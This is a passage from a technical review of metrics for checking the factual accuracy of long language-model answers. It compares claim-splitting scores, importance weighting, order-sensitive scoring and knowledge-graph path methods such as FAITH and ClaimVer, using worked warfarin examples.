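By comparison, none of the training methods changed the precision of full-length biographies by more than about 7 points. On the common tests, no method substantially improved on the untrained model. One method had a small but statistically significant gain on biographies after the relevance filter, with *K* at 20. Adding another run of that method to the pool raised the median to 23, and with *K* at 23 the gain was no longer significant.

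The change of evidence had the largest effect on precision. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while nearly every claim supported by Wikipedia was also supported by the web. Much of the drop was therefore due to information missing from the articles. The effect varied by model, and two of the retrained models moved from slightly below the untrained one to slightly above it. A researcher could thus reach opposite conclusions about those two models by choosing a different source.

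To find out how often VeriScore's verdicts were right, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They chose 50 claims from each of the six models, with similar numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. Both decided that 24 of the 300 were not really claims.

VeriScore matched the human verdict on 84% of the claims on which the two people agreed. This is a good result, but it excludes the harder claims, the 22% on which they disagreed. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all claims, the untrained model's reported precision of 35% on biographies would mean that the evidence supported about 57% of its claims. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and did not reflect the natural mix of claims, but the reported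 precision is probably too low.

These results come from one small model, which the researchers trained only once with each method and for less time than some of the original papers did, so they are weak evidence of how well the training methods can work at their best. They are much better evidence about VeriScore, because scoring the same answers in different ways shows directly how much the score depends on each scoring choice.

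### A wrong dose and a wrong date

Because FActScore gives every claim equal weight, a wrong dose lowers an answer's score no more than a wrong approval date does.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how little a crucial error can affect an accuracy score. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph answering each of 6,733 questions, then either delete or falsify the most important piece of information in it. When the question asked which tribe Geronimo, an Apache leader, belonged to, the falsified answer began by calling him a leader of the Sioux but was otherwise unchanged.

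On questions with a single correct answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6 to 76.6. Deleting the fact instead raised the score slightly, to 82.8.

VITAL, a proposed fix, has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and calculates precision for the vital claims alone. This score fell from 72.8 to 48.7 when the key fact was false, but it did not detect deletions. Detecting those requires a measure of recall, such as the share of vital reference facts that the answers covered, which fell from 52.4% to 27.5% after a deletion.

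VITAL worked less well on open-ended questions, where its precision fell only from 82.7 to 75.4. A biography has no single most important fact, and the model labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital. A stricter version flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. On questions with one correct answer, it flagged 90% of the falsified answers but also 45% of the originals. Some of the originals may have contained real errors, since nobody had corrected them, but a warning on nearly half the unaltered answers would be of limited use to readers.

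Another option is to keep all the claims and give them different weights, as *MAD-Fact* (2025) does for both precision and recall. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, do this for recall. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (*r*) and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (*s*). The importance of a fact *f* is:

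imp(*f*) = α(*r* − 1)/4 + β(*s* − 1)/4

The weights α and β set how much each of the two ratings counts. Recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

For the warfarin question, suppose that both weights are 1 and that there are three reference facts:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
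| It blocks vitamin K recycling | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Patients take it by mouth | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

An answer with only the first fact, the warning, has an ordinary recall of 0.33 but a weighted recall of 0.67. For an answer with only the other two facts, these figures are reversed. Weighted recall is therefore higher for the answer with the warning.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts. The figures below give every fact the same weight and show precision followed by recall, in per cent:

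| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. When they ranked the facts by importance, they found that models covered a few of the most important facts more reliably than the whole list. Writing more did not help much. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made over 50% more claims than GPT-4o mini, but its recall was less than 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower.

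The very low precision on biographies probably has more to do with the evidence than with the models. Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 8% here but 35% in the study by Amatya and colleagues, which used web search and biographies of different people. In Jafari and colleagues' test, the retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the claims that failed.

Importance ratings are also uncertain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had two language models grade 613 facts for clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, using the same instructions. The models disagreed on 15.2% of the facts. Wanner and colleagues don't specify where the weights should come from, but suggest that they may depend on the user and the topic. In medicine, the likely harm of an error is a sensible basis. Wu and colleagues weight errors this way, but they needed a panel of 29 physicians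 to rate the actions.

### True claims in a misleading order

A text can mislead even if each of its claims is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example. In the true account, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The misleading account puts the outing first, which suggests that it provoked the violence. FActScore checks each event separately, so it does not detect the misleading order.

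To test this weakness, the researchers had GPT-4o mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events. A program reordered the events, and the model wrote them up as a new, fluent story. The researchers then measured how often a score ranked the true summary above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%. GPT-4o mini, which FActScore used to check the claims, reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, because it then had the information that splitting the text removes.

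Their repair, DoveScore, separates facts about events from descriptive facts, for which order does not matter. It checks each fact and then compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts that are correct)

Here α is the share of facts that are events. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a patient starts warfarin, then has a bleed, and then stops the drug. If a summary puts the bleed before the first dose, warfarin no longer looks like a possible cause. All three claims are true, so FActScore gives 3/3. One of the three pairs is in the wrong order, so DoveScore gives 0.67.

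DoveScore scored 65.3% on the test, far above FActScore but only about one point above using GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text. On stories with the fewest changes in order, it scored 57.9%, slightly below the best whole-text judge. It detects only errors of order, so a summary that keeps the events in sequence but wrongly states that one caused another needs a separate check.

### Scoring the structure of an answer

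GAMUT, the completeness test by Chen and colleagues, tries to deal with several of these problems together. It contains 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has a list of about 15 checks, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted from web sources and people then revised. The checks can represent more than single facts:

- For a list where every item matters, such as the main ingredients of a dish, there is one check per item.
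- For an open-ended list, a check might require at least two of seven valid examples, with some extra credit for naming more.
- For a process, there is a check for each step and another for the order.
- For a relationship, the checks cover both the related thing and how it is connected or different.

Only 2% of the questions needed nothing but isolated facts. Open-ended lists appeared in 86%, processes in 17% and explicit relationships in 6%.

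Each check belongs to one of three levels of importance. A language model decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, omits the information or contradicts it. The score for each level is:

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

If an answer meets seven of ten checks and omits three, it scores 0.70. If it contradicts one of those three instead of omitting it, the score falls to 5/11, or 0.45. The final score weights essential checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and background ones at 0.1.

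Omissions were much more common than contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score, 58.7%, omitted the information for 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer (2.6%) but omitted more (38.6%). Some omissions occurred because the models didn't recognise what was in the photograph. When the researchers named the subject in the question and removed the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%.

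The ranking did not depend much on which model was the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores for each model differed by less than 2 points. This agreement does not rule out a different bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the first draft of the checks and may have included the kind of facts it tends to mention itself.

Unlike FActScore, GAMUT does not penalize false additions. If an answer names a dish outside the list of valid examples, the score does not change, even if the dish is made up. GAMUT therefore needs a separate measure of precision to catch them. Extending GAMUT also takes a lot of human work, because people have to check a new list for every question.

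### Which problems a knowledge graph would share

Some of the variation that Amatya and colleagues found is specific to checking claims against text, where the program has to find the right passages and use a language model to judge whether they support the claim. A fixed knowledge graph avoids the web search and records each relation explicitly. But a program still has to extract claims from the answer, and if it uses a language model, the extracted claims may vary between runs. Switching graphs could also change the scores, much as switching from the web to Wikipedia did.

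The problems with recall, relevance, importance and order come from averaging over separate claims, so they also affect an average over triples. If someone asks about warfarin in pregnancy and the answer says only that warfarin is an anticoagulant, the answer can get a perfect score because its one claim matches the graph. A false contraindication and a false drug class each count as one wrong triple. A basic triple also doesn't record when an event happened, so checking triples separately would not reveal that a summary had wrongly put a bleed before the first dose.

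A knowledge graph could make recall easier to measure, because a program can list every fact the graph contains about warfarin. But a graph as large as UMLS may contain far more facts about a drug than a good answer should mention, so someone still has to decide which ones belong in the answer.

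## Checking claims against paths in a knowledge graph

In the 2010s, researchers began using paths in a knowledge graph to score single facts already written as triples. FAITH applies this method to long medical answers, and its formula combines parts of two earlier formulas.

### Scoring a single fact by its best path

Looking up a triple can only confirm facts that the graph already contains. In *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015) tried to assess missing facts as well, using the surrounding facts in the graph. They built a graph of 3 million entities and about 23 million edges from DBpedia, a database of facts from the summary panels beside Wikipedia articles. They expected a short path to connect the subject and object of a true statement, but not those of a false one.

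Some short paths are poor evidence, however. Nearly any two Americans have a path through the node "United States", which says little about how they are related. The method therefore penalises paths through nodes with many connections:

*W*(path) = 1 / (1 + log *k*(*v*₂) + … + log *k*(*v*ₙ₋₁))

Here *v*₁ is the subject, *v*ₙ is the object, and the nodes from *v*₂ to *v*ₙ₋₁ lie between them. *k*(*v*) is the number of statements in the graph that involve *v*. The statement's score is the highest *W* of any path between its subject and object. A direct edge has no nodes in between, so it scores 1.

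Suppose two paths link the same two entities, one through a node with 10 connections and the other through a node with 100,000. With natural logarithms, the first path scores 1/(1 + 2.3), or 0.30, and the second scores 1/(1 + 11.5), or 0.08. A longer path through two nodes with 10 connections each would score 0.18, still more than the second path. In an example from the paper, the best path for the false statement that Barack Obama is a Muslim runs through the node for Canada, which has so many connections that the statement gets a low score.

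To test the method, Ciampaglia and colleagues paired every subject in a category with every object, such as 187 capital cities with 187 countries, so most of the statements were false. They removed the edges that directly recorded the true statements, then measured how often a true statement scored higher than a false one, where guessing gives 50%. The result was 95% for the directors of Oscar-winning films and the capitals of countries, 98% for the spouses of US presidents, but only 61% for the capitals of US states.

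A harder test used statements about people's degrees and the institutions they belonged to, taken from the text of Wikipedia articles. Five people had rated each statement. The rank correlation between the method's scores and these ratings was only 0.17 for degrees and 0.09 for institutions, so the method was much less useful for facts about people with few connections in the graph.

The formula also ignores what the edges mean. If a graph records that warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy, the false claim that it is indicated gets the maximum score of 1, because an edge directly connects the two nodes. The program ignores the direction of edges too, so "the police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed the police" would get the same score. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledge that this version can check only the simplest relations, such as "is a", and that negation would require a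 more complex formula.

### Taking the relation into account

Two years later, part of the same team tried to correct this in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues, 2017), which gave more weight to edges relevant to the claim. For a claim about a marriage, an edge labelled "child" is better evidence than one about geology.

They measured how closely two relations are connected from the graph itself. A program counts how often edges with each pair of labels meet at the same node. It stores the counts in a *contracted line graph*, which has one node for every relation. "Spouse" and "child" edges often meet at the same person, so these two relations get a high count. Very common relations would dominate the raw counts, so the program adjusts them:

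*C*′ᵢⱼ = log(1 + *C*ᵢⱼ) × log(*R* / *n*ⱼ)

*C*ᵢⱼ is the number of times relations *i* and *j* meet, *R* is the number of different relations in the graph, and *n*ⱼ is the number of relations that *j* meets at least once. Each relation then has a row of numbers, and the similarity of two relations, *u*, is the cosine between their rows. None of the numbers is negative, so *u* lies between 0 and 1. It is high when two relations tend to meet the same other relations.

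The new score, KL-REL, divides each part of the path's length by this similarity:

score = 1 / [ Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ⁻¹ log *k*(*v*ᵢ) / *u*(*r*ᵢ₋₁, *p*) + 1 / *u*(*r*ₙ₋₁, *p*) ]

Here *p* is the relation in the claim and *r*ᵢ is the relation between *v*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ₊₁. Dividing by a small *u* gives a large number, so an edge barely related to the claim makes the path count as longer. The last term does the same for the final edge, but adds no penalty when the object has many connections.

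The table compares this score with the 2015 formula and with TransE, which does not use paths. It shows the percentage of times each method scored a true fact above a false one.

| Facts tested | 2015 formula | KL-REL | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battles and their commanders | 63.6 | 86.3 | 53.2 |
| People's academic degrees | 62.3 | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| Where people studied | 87.6 | 85.6 | 45.0 |
| Average of eight constructed test sets | 89.8 | 94.5 | 74.9 |
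| Average of six sets based on human ratings | 86.7 | 91.6 | 63.8 |

Relation similarity greatly improved results for battles and degrees but slightly lowered them for places of study. In statistical tests, none of the study's dozen methods was clearly the best overall.

Most of these false facts paired a subject with the wrong object, such as a book with the wrong author. The tests therefore mainly show whether a score can identify the right object. They are weaker evidence about claims, like Answer B, that connect the right two things by the wrong relation.

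### TransE: scoring a triple without a path

TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, represents each entity and each relation by a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position or a direction in space. Fan et al. (2015), in *Parallel Knowledge Embedding with MapReduce on a Multi-core Processor*, describe the idea as treating a relation as a movement from one entity to another. If a triple is true, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's vector:

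*d* = ‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

Here **h** is the subject, **r** is the relation, **t** is the object, and *d* is how far the movement misses. A small distance means the triple is plausible.

The program learns the vectors from the graph. As *Leveraging Lexical Resources for Learning Entity Embeddings in Multi-Relational Data* (2016) explains, it takes a true triple and replaces the subject or object with a random entity, which usually makes the triple false. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the following sum over all such pairs:

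*L* = Σ max(0, γ + *d*(true triple) − *d*(false triple))

A pair adds nothing to the sum once the false triple's distance exceeds the true one's by at least the margin γ. Every entity vector must have length 1. Otherwise, the program could reduce the sum just by making the vectors longer.

A two-dimensional example shows how this could work for warfarin. Suppose that the program has learned these vectors:

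- warfarin (0.6, 0.8), pregnancy (1, 0) and blood clots (0, 1)
- "contraindicated in" (0.4, −0.8) and "indicated in" (−0.6, 0.2)

Adding "contraindicated in" to warfarin gives (1, 0), the position of pregnancy. Adding "indicated in" gives (0, 1), the position of blood clots, which is 1.41 away from pregnancy. TransE can therefore reject Answer B even though the graph has a direct edge between warfarin and pregnancy.

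Real vectors are longer (Shiralkar and colleagues used 100 numbers for each), but adding the vectors for warfarin and "contraindicated in" still gives a single point, although the drug has several contraindications. The program has to place all of them near that point or leave some with larger errors. In the tests by Shiralkar and colleagues, TransE did worse on average than both path methods. It also offers no path that a person could inspect to see why a claim scored badly.

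### How FAITH gets from an answer to a path

The three methods above start with one triple whose entities are already nodes in the graph. A chatbot's answer is free text, so Zhou and colleagues added two steps before the search for a path.

In the first step, GPT-4o extracts the claims. It lists all the medical entities in the answer and then determines the relations between them, guided by five examples written by clinicians. One claim from the paper is that a dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis, a lung disease. The program prompts GPT-4o over several rounds to find claims it has missed, and uses a further prompt to make it check the extracted claims skeptically for any it may have invented.

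Zhou and colleagues tested this step on two collections of biomedical text in which people had marked the relations. BioRED covers several kinds of relation, and DDI13 covers drug interactions. All four versions of the prompt they tested did better on both collections than QuickUMLS, the string-matching program that MEDCON uses. The extra rounds mainly increased recall, the suspicious re-reading helped maintain precision, and combining the two worked best. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller models Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 made the results slightly worse, while GPT-4o mini did almost as well as GPT-4o.

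These tests suggest the step does not depend on one expensive model. But QuickUMLS only finds concept names and was not designed to identify relations, so outperforming it is a modest achievement. The test texts also differ from the answers FAITH has to process. Scientific writing contains little of the advice and reassurance that FActScore's splitting method handled poorly in doctors' replies.

The second step matches the entities in each claim to nodes. UMLS gives every concept a code, called a *concept unique identifier*, shared by all its synonyms and spellings. FAITH looks up the codes for the claim's entities and the graph's nodes, so "haemoptysis" in an answer matches "Hemoptysis" in the graph (both mean coughing up blood). Earlier researchers could often skip this step because they took their test facts from the graph they used for checking. FAITH excludes a claim from the score if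 either entity has no match.

FAITH then searches for the shortest path between the two nodes. Checking every path would take far too long in a graph as large as UMLS. Using only one path loses some evidence, but the loss may be small. Shiralkar and colleagues also tested a method that combines many paths, and it worked best on average with only two paths. That method took about six minutes per fact on a laptop.

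The choice of path could matter more. The 2015 method chose its path partly by how general the nodes were. If FAITH searches by number of relations alone, it may select a two-relation path through a very general concept over a three-relation path through specific ones.

### FAITH's score for a claim

The score has two parts. The first is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim:

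*S*(*p*, *t*) = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ cos(*r*ᵢ, *r̂*)

Here *t* is the claim, *r̂* is its relation, *p* is a path with *k* entities, *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th relation on that path, and cos is the cosine between the embeddings of two relations.

The second part adapts KL-REL, and the claim's score is the product of the two:

*W*(*p*, *t*) = *S*(*p*, *t*) × [ Σᵢ₌₂ᵏ⁻¹ e^(α PR(*e*ᵢ)) / *u*(*r*ᵢ₋₁, *r̂*) + 1 / *u*(*r*ₖ₋₁, *r̂*) ]⁻¹

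The sum covers the entities between the two ends of the path, with *e*ᵢ as the *i*-th entity. PR(*e*ᵢ) is its PageRank, a measure of centrality in a network that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A node has a high PageRank if many other nodes link to it, especially central ones. The constant α, which Zhou and colleagues set to 100, controls how strongly the formula penalises central nodes. As in KL-REL, *u* is the similarity of two relations according to the contracted line graph. The exponent −1 means 1 divided by the value in the brackets.

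Take a path with two relations and one entity in between. Suppose that the average similarity *S* is 0.6, the middle entity has a PageRank of 0.002, and the values of *u* are 0.8 for the first relation and 0.9 for the second:

1. The penalty for the middle entity is e^(100 × 0.002) = e^0.2, or about 1.22.
2. Dividing by the first relation's *u* gives 1.22 / 0.8 = 1.53.
3. The last relation adds 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, for a total of 2.64.
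4. The claim's score is 0.6 / 2.64, or about 0.23.

The score for the whole answer is the average over its *n* scored claims:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*p*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)

The length of a claim's path limits its FAITH score, so an answer's score is not the percentage of its claims that are true. Every relation on the path adds at least 1 to the value in the brackets, because the exponential is never less than 1 and *u* is never more than 1. A claim with a path of two relations can therefore score at most 0.50, and one with three relations at most 0.33, even if it is true. An entirely true answer can score well below 1 if UMLS records its facts only indirectly. This makes FAITH scores more suitable for comparing answers on similar subjects than for judging a single answer against a fixed standard.

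The penalty for general concepts probably has little effect. In the standard definition, the PageRanks of all nodes add up to 1. With 3.4 million concepts, the average is about 0.0000003, which gives a penalty factor of 1.00003. The value of 0.002 in the example is about 6,800 times the average, and at most 500 concepts could have a PageRank that high. Unless the program rescales the values, the score of most claims depends almost entirely on path length and the similarity of the relations. The 2015 formula penalized general concepts much more heavily, and even a node with ten connections lowered the score from 1 to 0.30.

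### Can the score detect a contradiction?

Zhou and colleagues interpret a positive score as agreement with medical knowledge and a negative score as a sign of contradiction. But the exponential in the formula is always positive, and so is *u* if the program calculates it as Shiralkar and colleagues did. The score's sign must therefore come from *S*, the average cosine between relation embeddings, which measures similarity rather than logical agreement.

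Answer B, "Warfarin is indicated in pregnancy", shows why this matters. Suppose that the graph has a direct edge labelled "contraindicated in" from warfarin to pregnancy. The path then has only one relation, and the formula becomes:

*W* = cos("contraindicated in", "indicated in") × *u*("contraindicated in", "indicated in")

Both the cosine and *u* may well be high. Embeddings learned from text are often similar for words with opposite meanings, which is also why BERTScore handles opposites poorly. In the graph, both relations connect drugs with medical conditions, so they probably meet many of the same other relations, which makes *u* high. If the cosine is 0.8 and *u* is 0.9, the false answer scores 0.72.

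The table compares this with the two true answers, on the assumption that the program recognises "should not take" in Answer A as a contraindication and that the vitamin K fact in Answer C has the two-relation path from the worked example.

| Answer | Path in the graph | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, matched to "pregnancy" | Direct edge, same relation | 1.00 |
| A, matched to "pregnant women" | Two relations | At most 0.50 |
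| B (false) | Direct edge, opposite relation | 0.72 |
| C, average of two claims | Direct edge (1.00) and two relations (0.23) | 0.61 |

The false answer scores higher than C because C's true statement about vitamin K lowers its average. It also scores higher than A if the program matches "pregnant women" to the separate UMLS concept of that name, because the path to warfarin then needs an extra relation.

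These values are invented, and a different kind of embedding could change the result. In the TransE example, the vectors for "indicated in" and "contraindicated in" have a cosine of −0.71, which would give Answer B a score of −0.64. Embeddings learned from a graph may therefore separate the two relations better than embeddings learned from text. The main text of the paper does not specify which kind FAITH uses. Even with good embeddings, a negative cosine does not necessarily mean that two relations contradict each other, since very different relations can both hold.

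For longer paths, an average of cosines also fails to capture what the relations mean in combination. Suppose that a drug inhibits an enzyme that inhibits the release of a hormone. The drug should then increase the hormone's release. If an answer claims that the drug inhibits release, both relations on the path are identical to the claim's relation, so *S* and both values of *u* are 1. This false claim gets about 0.50, the highest score possible for a path of two relations. The true claim, that the drug increases release, would score lower.

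FAITH should do better with false claims that connect barely related things, since the path between them will usually be long. Such claims may be common enough to explain why FAITH tended to score true claims higher than false ones on two sets of medical claims with known answers. They may also help explain its comparatively high correlation with clinicians' ratings. Both results only require false claims to score lower than true ones, even if their scores aren't negative. The formula is weakest when an answer names the right drug and condition but gets the relation between them wrong, which can be the most dangerous kind of error in medicine.

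The program could catch the clearest contradictions with a list of incompatible relations, such as "indicated in" and "contraindicated in". It would mark a claim as contradicted whenever the graph had a direct edge between the same two entities with the opposite label. This would not help with longer paths, where the program has to work out what several relations imply together.

### ClaimVer: a language model reads the triples

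Another way to recognise contradictions is to give the triples to a language model. *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) does this with Wikidata, a general knowledge graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It finds the entities in a text, searches for paths of up to three relations between them, and keeps at most four paths. A language model then receives the text and the triples from these paths. In a single step, it splits the text into claims and labels each one *attributable* (the triples support it), *contradictory*, or *extrapolatory* (the triples don't contain enough information).

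Because the model reads the relations instead of comparing their embeddings, it can detect that one relation excludes another. In one test, the claim was that Southwest Airlines has never operated any Boeing 737 models. The graph lists the airline as an operator of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the model labelled the claim contradictory. The similarity of the words "operator" and "operated" would have suggested agreement. Given a triple recording that warfarin is contraindicated in pregnancy, the same approach could reject Answer B.

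The drawback is that the model may use information that the graph did not provide. In another example, the claim was that Airbus is based in Blagnac, a suburb of Toulouse. The model labelled it attributable, with the explanation that the triples confirmed it. The three triples place an Airbus company and Blagnac in France, and the headquarters of another Airbus company in Toulouse. None connects Blagnac with Toulouse or Airbus. The fact presumably came from the model's training. This did no harm here, but an error from training could enter a verdict in the same way, and would be hard to notice because the verdict comes with a list of real triples.

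Dammu and colleagues tested eight small models on 1,677 claims. GPT-4 produced the reference labels, which the researchers partly checked by hand. The best model, Solar-10.7B, marked exactly the same stretch of text as the reference for 1,031 claims, and its labels for those were 89% accurate. The 89% excludes the other 39% of claims, so it is not the accuracy for the whole test. For some of the excluded claims, the model may have split the text in a different but valid way.

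ClaimVer also gives each text a score. An attributable claim counts as 2 and a contradictory one as −1. An extrapolatory claim counts as 1 if the model found relevant triples and 0 if it did not. The program multiplies each value by a match score, which measures how closely the triples resemble the claim, and adds the results to get *x*. It then converts *x* to a number between 0 and 1:

KAS = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ*x*)), with γ = 3 if *x* is negative and γ = 1 otherwise

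The larger γ makes errors count for more than correct statements. The claim about Southwest Airlines had a match score of 0.933, so *x* is −0.933 and the text scores 0.057. A text scores 0.5 if the graph has no evidence about it.

The published examples don't quite follow the published formula. One text contains a supported claim about the location of Crater Lake, with a match score of 0.942, and a claim about the lake's colour for which there are no triples. The formula gives *x* = 1.88 and a score of 0.87, but the paper reports 0.719, which is the result if the program averages the claims instead of adding them. An average is better for long answers because, with a sum, a long text could score close to 1 by containing many supported claims, even if some others were false.

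Some later work uses a graph as only one of several sources. Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025) combine a knowledge graph with a language model and web search in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*. They do this because checkers that use only a graph give precise evidence but cover few claims or work slowly.

### GraphEval: turning the graph into questions

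A graph can also supply questions for a model. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents GraphEval, which turns the more than 10 million triples in DBpedia into statements that a model has to judge. GPT-4 wrote a sentence template for each relation, such as "{head} was born in {tail}", and people reviewed the templates. There are fewer than 1,000 relations, so this took far less work than writing questions by hand.

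A model could get a perfect score on true statements by always agreeing, so GraphEval also creates false statements by replacing part of a triple at random, for instance changing Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Chicago. The model can answer "true", "false" or "I don't know". *Correctness* is the share of answers that are right, and *truthfulness* is the share that are either right or "I don't know".

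Asking a model millions of questions would still take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues instead ask it a small sample of them and train a simple classifier to predict the model's answers from its internal activity while it reads a statement. The model then reads the remaining statements without writing any answers.

This measures how well a model knows the facts in a graph. It does not check the text a model writes, so it could not score the three warfarin answers. A model may judge a statement correctly when asked directly and still get the same fact wrong in a long answer.

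A different method, also called *GraphEval* (Sansford and colleagues, 2024), extracts triples from a model's output and checks each one against a document that the user supplied.

### Graphs made from a document or from repeated answers

FAITH and ClaimVer use external graphs, which exist independently of the answer. Other systems build a new graph for each text they check. These systems may also be described as using knowledge graphs to detect factual errors, but their scores depend on a different source and can mean something else.

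*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extracts one graph from a claim and another from the document that should support it. A neural network converts each graph into an embedding. A language model then takes both embeddings and the original texts, and predicts in one step whether the document supports the claim. The graphs are meant to help the model follow connections between distant parts of a long document.

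On seven test sets, Llama 3.3 70B had an average balanced accuracy of 65.3% alone and 71.1% with GraphCheck. Most of the gain came from the four general sets, where the average rose from 56.4% to 65.7%. On the three medical sets, the average rose only from 77.2% to 78.2%, and accuracy fell on one of them. The method also did less well on sets with longer claims, which Chen and colleagues attribute to details that get lost when a program turns text into triples. FAITH could lose details in the same way, and because it scores only the triples, it cannot recover them from the original text.

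GraphCheck measures faithfulness to a document, so Answer B would count as supported if the document made the same mistake.

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, use no outside source at all. They ask a model the same question several times and extract a graph from each response, on the theory that a model tends to repeat what it knows and to vary what it invents. For a fact *f* in the first response, the simplest version of the score is:

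*H*(*f*) = 1 − (number of other responses whose graph contains *f*) / (number of other responses)

If a fact appears in 14 of 20 other responses, its score is 0.30. A higher score means the fact is more likely to be invented. When the program extracts graphs from the other responses, it reuses the entities and relations it found in the first response, so that different names for the same thing do not count as different facts. Another version has a language model decide whether each graph supports the fact, which allows for differences in wording.

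Checking individual facts proved useful for correcting text. When Sawczyn and colleagues gave a correction program a list of suspect facts, the factual content of the text increased by 35.5% compared with a baseline. The increase was only 10.6% with a list of suspect sentences from an older method. A sentence may contain several facts, so a list of facts identifies more precisely what to change.

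Because FactSelfCheck needs no database, it can check claims on subjects that no graph covers. But it measures consistency, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats in every response. If all 20 other responses also wrongly state that warfarin is indicated in pregnancy, the claim scores 0, the same as a well-known fact.

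## When the knowledge source is silent or too simple

No encyclopaedia or knowledge graph contains every fact, so a program that checks claims against one will regularly find no evidence either way. It can count such a claim as an error, leave it out of the score, or look for evidence elsewhere. This choice can affect scores more than a real difference in accuracy between two models does.

### Missing facts and false facts

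Under a *closed-world* reading, a source contains every relevant fact, so anything missing from it is false. For example, if a railway timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., there is none. Under an *open-world* reading, a missing fact is unknown. Hospital records usually need this reading because staff may not have recorded everything that happened. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks claims about a patient against the patient's record. If someone claims that the patient took a blood thinner and the record lists none, the program returns "Not Enough Information".

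FActScore uses the closed-world reading, since it counts every claim its knowledge source does not support as unsupported. FAITH uses the open-world reading for claims that mention something it cannot find in the graph, and excludes them from the score. Zhou and colleagues call this a conservative choice because FAITH then scores only claims for which reliable knowledge is available. Excluding the other claims prevents some wrong verdicts, but it can make an answer look more accurate than it is.

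Whether a missing fact should count as false or unknown depends on the kind of fact. A graph may list the capital of every country but only some of the side effects of each drug. If the graph has no edge for a claimed capital, the claim is almost certainly false. A missing side effect is much weaker evidence of an error, because doctors keep discovering new ones. Some relations allow only one value. If a graph records a person's date of birth, a program can reject any other date without assuming that the rest of the graph is complete.

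### Ten claims, two scores

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which eight are true. The source contains six of the true claims, contradicts one of the false ones, and has no information about the other three.

| Claims | Number | Closed-world rule | Uncovered claims dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and in the source | 6 | Correct | Correct |
| True but absent | 2 | Error | No verdict |
| False and contradicted | 1 | Error | Error |
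| False and absent | 1 | Error | No verdict |
| Score | | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

The true precision is 0.80. The closed-world rule gives too low a score because it wrongly rejects two true claims. Dropping claims gives too high a score. It produces no wrong verdicts, but it misses one of the two false claims.

The source's coverage is 7/10, or 70%, and this figure shows how uncertain the result is. If a source correctly supports *s* of an answer's *n* claims and correctly contradicts *c* of them, then:

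*s*/*n* ≤ true precision ≤ (*n* − *c*)/*n*

Here the range runs from 0.60, if all three uncovered claims are false, to 0.90, if all three are true. Its width is always 1 minus the coverage. The closed-world rule gives the lowest value in the range. Dropping the uncovered claims gives *s*/(*s* + *c*), which is correct only if uncovered claims are true as often as covered ones.

That assumption will often be too generous, because sources tend to omit obscure facts and language models tend to get those same facts wrong. ChatGPT often did so in its biographies of little-known people.

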